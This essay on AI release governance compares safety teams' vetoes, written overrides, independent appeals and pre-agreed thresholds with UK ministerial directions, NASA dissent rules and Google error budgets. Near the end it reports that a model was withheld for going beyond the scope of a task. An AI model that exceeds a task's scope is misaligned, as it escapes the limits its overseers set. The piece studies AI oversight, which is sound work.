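British civil servants cannot block a minister's decision, but they can require the minister to put it in writing. Each department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior official, who must object to spending that fails any of four tests. The Institute for Government, a think tank, lists these as regularity, propriety, value for money and feasibility. The first two concern whether Parliament has authorised the spending. If the minister wants to go ahead anyway, the official asks for a written order, called a ministerial direction, and then carries it out. The minister is responsible for the result.

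Since 2011 the government has normally had to publish these orders, according to *Ministerial Directions*, its official collection of them. If an order must stay secret temporarily, the accounting officer still sends it to the chairs of two parliamentary committees, explains why it is secret and says when it should be possible to publish it, according to a Treasury answer on the website Parallel Parliament.

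On 29 June 2015 ministers ordered officials to pay a grant to Kids Company, a charity for vulnerable children, and the charity closed about five weeks later. The Institute for Government remarked on how unusual it was for events to vindicate an objection so quickly. It wanted the government to publish such orders promptly as a matter of course, since even this one had taken 17 days to appear. (In 2021 a High Court judge found that the charity would probably have survived without unfounded allegations of abuse, so the objection looks less clearly right than it did.)

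Under a rule like this, the AI company's safety team would refuse approval on Monday evening and submit its evidence. The launch would stay blocked unless the chief executive signed an override by noon on Wednesday, explaining why a 3% failure rate was acceptable or how soon the company would reduce it. The board would receive the signed override a day before the launch, in time to intervene, and the law could require the company to send a copy to a regulator.

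If the team was wrong to object, the model would still launch on schedule, and the override would only have required a letter. If the team was right, the letter would show who had accepted the risk and why, though it would not protect the hospital. If the team approved an unsafe model, the chief executive would have nothing to answer for, and the team's signature would be on record. That could tempt the team to refuse too often, since it risks little by refusing when someone else can lift the block. Peter Riddell, who ran the Institute for Government, explained in Civil Service World that senior officials want the written order to protect themselves when a parliamentary committee questions them.

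### An appeal to a separate authority

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. NASA (2013) traces two of its later reforms, technical authorities and the protection of dissenting opinions, to the accident investigators' report. Technical authorities are engineering, safety or health specialists who don't report to the same managers as the people responsible for a project's budget and schedule. Under an earlier version of the rules, described in NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, when technical authorities gave directions about requirements they had set, a project manager had to obey or ask for a review at a higher level.

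Individuals can object too. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) explains that someone who thinks a decision is against NASA's interests and important enough to need prompt review can appeal it level by level, up to the agency's administrator. NASA prefers to settle such disputes before acting, but a manager may go ahead at risk in the meantime if the next level of management knows.

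In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle *Discovery*, because foam might break off its fuel tank, as it had on *Columbia*. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons but decided to go ahead, and *Discovery* launched on 4 July. The two officials did not contest his decision, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight went well, though one safe flight is little evidence that the risk was acceptable. The administrator is NASA's equivalent of a chief executive, so an AI company that wanted the outcome of an appeal to bind its executives would need someone else to make the final decision.

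The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sends technical disagreements to a three-person panel, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a similar process for a government-run project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The objector could stay anonymous by sending a representative, since fear of retaliation often keeps people from using such channels.

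In the launch example, the head of product could appeal on Monday to a panel of three: a security engineer from another division, an outside expert and a director. The panel would hear both sides on Tuesday and rule in writing by noon on Wednesday, and the launch would wait for the ruling. If the panel found that the safety team was wrong, the company would lose no time. But the panel would have only two days and the same 200 attempts as evidence, so the company would need a rule for what happens if the panel cannot decide. If the safety team wrongly approved the model, one worried engineer could still go to the panel, a safeguard that neither an expiring hold nor a written override provides.

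### A threshold agreed in advance

Google limits how often an online service may fail before its developers have to stop changing it. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out the rules for a mobile game whose servers should answer 99.9% of requests correctly. If players send a million requests in four weeks, the game has an "error budget" of 1,000 failures. Once the budget is used up, the team stops all changes and releases, except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent bugs, until failures over the previous four weeks are back within the budget. If people disagree about how the budget is calculated or what the team must do, the chief technology officer decides.

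Google's *Implementing SLOs* says that this works only if everyone with a stake has approved the target, the people responsible for meeting it think they can, and the organisation has committed itself in a written policy. Staff then have less to argue about during a crisis.

An AI company cannot accept a set number of attacks on hospitals the way a game company can accept a set number of harmless failures. Its threshold for halting a release therefore has to be based on failures in tests, or on abilities that would be dangerous without better safeguards. In December 2025, METR found that the safety frameworks of 9 out of 12 companies included conditions for halting a release.

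One of those conditions took effect in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company acted on preliminary results because it could not rule out that the model was Critical. It became confident that Astra had crossed the threshold more than three weeks later. No safety team had to convince anyone that the uncertainty was enough to justify a pause.

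Suppose the board of the company in the example had ruled in January that no model may be released if more than 1% of attempts succeed in a standard test of cyber misuse. If that test included the new trick and gave Monday's result of 3%, the launch would stop automatically and the result would go on record. This would happen even if the safety team was too relaxed about the risk. The company could still fix security flaws in its older models, and the launch would be back on as soon as the new model passed. But if the test did not include the trick, the model might score 0.5%, and the launch would go ahead however worried the team was.

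A small test can also give the wrong result by chance. If the limit is a 1% failure rate, a model that fails 2% of the time has about a 40% chance of passing a test of 100 attempts by failing no more than once. With 1,000 attempts, its chance of passing falls to about 1%. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, recommend building a margin of safety into thresholds to allow for this kind of uncertainty.

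### Which objections the limits weaken

| Design | Too many false alarms | One narrow view of risk | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold that lapses | Much weaker, because a false alarm costs days | Hardly weaker, because the team still chooses what to object to | Weaker, because few customers leave within a week |
| Override with written reasons | Weaker if executives can recognise a false alarm | Weaker, because executives can consider other harms and benefits | Weaker, because executives can point to a riskier rival and the board can check |
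| Appeal to a separate authority | Weaker if the authority judges independently | Much weaker if its members come from other fields | Weaker only if the authority may consider rivals |
| Threshold agreed in advance | Depends on where the company sets it | Weaker if outsiders help to set it | Much weaker if rivals adopt the same threshold |

Whether overrides reduce false alarms depends on who makes them. In the earlier example of 1,000 releases, a veto blocked 85.5 sound models and 10.5 unsound ones, and leadership had already approved all of them. If executives repeat their first judgement, they will override every objection. Suppose instead that reading the team's reasons leads them to override 80% of the false alarms and only 30% of the justified objections. The veto then stops 17.1 sound models and 7.35 unsound ones, so it is worthwhile if an unsound release does more than about 2.3 times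 as much harm as a sound one does good. For an absolute veto, that threshold is 8.1 times, and it stays there if executives override 80% of both kinds of objection.

A company can also hold back part of a model. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it let only a limited group of testers use the most powerful cyber tools, as Fried (2026) had reported it would in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. Ordinary customers have little reason to leave under this approach, and if the concern about hacking turns out to be a false alarm, students and doctors will still have had the rest of the model. Some security researchers would still lose tools they could have used well.

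### When overrides become routine

An executive who has signed one override without trouble may sign the next more easily. British ministers can overrule civil servants' objections to spending by issuing a formal direction. They issued 89 between 1990 and about 2020, or roughly three a year, according to Prospect's *No minister*. The number rose from seven in 2018 and five in 2019 to 19 in 2020, when most were to support businesses during the pandemic (Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds*). The jump reflects a real emergency more than carelessness, but an AI company in a close race could easily come to treat every launch as an emergency.

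Governments with similar rules also differ in how often they use overrides. agendaNi's *Ministerial directions* counts 36 directions in Northern Ireland before the pandemic, compared with 56 in England, which has about 30 times as many people. Scotland had five and Wales one. Ministers issued some of Northern Ireland's later directions because it had no agreed budget, so frequent overrides can indicate that ordinary decision-making has broken down.

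These counts do not show how often ministers reject advice. The Institute for Government says that ministers normally choose another option when officials warn them, and nobody counts the plans they drop. Prospect gives a more worrying reason for the low numbers: asking for a direction may damage an official's career, while ministers rarely suffer even when they were wrong. Safety staff whose jobs depend on the chief executive would have the same reason to keep quiet. An AI company that adopted written overrides should therefore report every objection and every override to its board, so that directors can see how many objections executives reject and notice if the objections stop.

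### Thresholds that move or never trigger

OpenAI announced the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework 11 days after saying that Astra might be Critical. It had a fair reason. As Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out, most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. But a company is only loosely bound by limits it can rewrite just as they start to cost money, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew its commitment to pause.

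Even limits on ordinary outages get relaxed under pressure. If a service uses up its monthly error budget in one day, the rule would halt its releases for a month, which Google Cloud (2018) concedes "may not be acceptable" in practice. It asks teams in that position to at least slow their releases drastically. A company could make its thresholds harder to change by applying revisions only to models it has not begun to train. Newman and colleagues go further, proposing that governments, academics and civil society help set the thresholds, which could also apply across the industry.

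Other thresholds are too vague to stop anything. METR notes that Microsoft, in its framework, says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible. Hastings-Woodhouse complained in 2025 that Anthropic had not said which capabilities would put a model at its next safety level, although the company expected to reach that level within two years. It can also be unclear who has to act. Google DeepMind's framework leaves release decisions to "the appropriate governance function". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework no credit for escalation procedures, which it doesn't mention, and very little for its advisory committees.

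A company could find such gaps early by testing its rules on invented disputes, as *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) does with a policy on outages at Google. Some problems will still fit no threshold. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for going beyond the scope of a task. None of the three capabilities that OpenAI's framework tracks covers that, so somebody had to use their judgement.

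### Investigations that outlast the hold

In the launch example, the safety team needs two weeks, but its hold lasts only one. Stops of a few seconds can be enough at Toyota because a team leader can usually see what is wrong with a seat belt. A weakness in a model's safeguards may take weeks to understand, and laboratory trials of biological risk take months.

The earlier break-even figure of 0.8, for a veto that only delays sound models, depends on further tests catching every unsound one. If half of the unsound models are released because the hold expires before tests catch them, the figure rises to 1.6. That is still far better than 8.1 for a permanent block, so a temporary hold makes sense for moderate harms even if it misses that many. Letting through half of the dangerous models is much harder to accept when the harm could be catastrophic.

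Executives could also get around a temporary veto by waiting for it to expire. If the hold ends on a fixed date whatever happens, a product team has little reason to lend the investigators its engineers or computing power. The company could address this by pausing the countdown whenever the safety team is waiting for access it has requested.

Hastings-Woodhouse would require more senior approval the longer a pause lasts. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, but might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour. The board and a senior government official would hear of a credible threat a few hours later. The board would then decide whether to continue the pause, and the technical team would have to present a safety case to the board before training resumed. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could abuse the power to halt, but thinks the need for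 senior approval after the first hour would limit the damage.

The proposal concerns training in a project without domestic rivals, and a company would need longer deadlines for a release. The head of safety might be able to delay a launch for a week and the board's safety committee for another month, while only the full board could delay it longer. OpenAI's safety committee already shares the board's power to delay a release, but the company's published rules do not give its safety staff an initial week to make their case.
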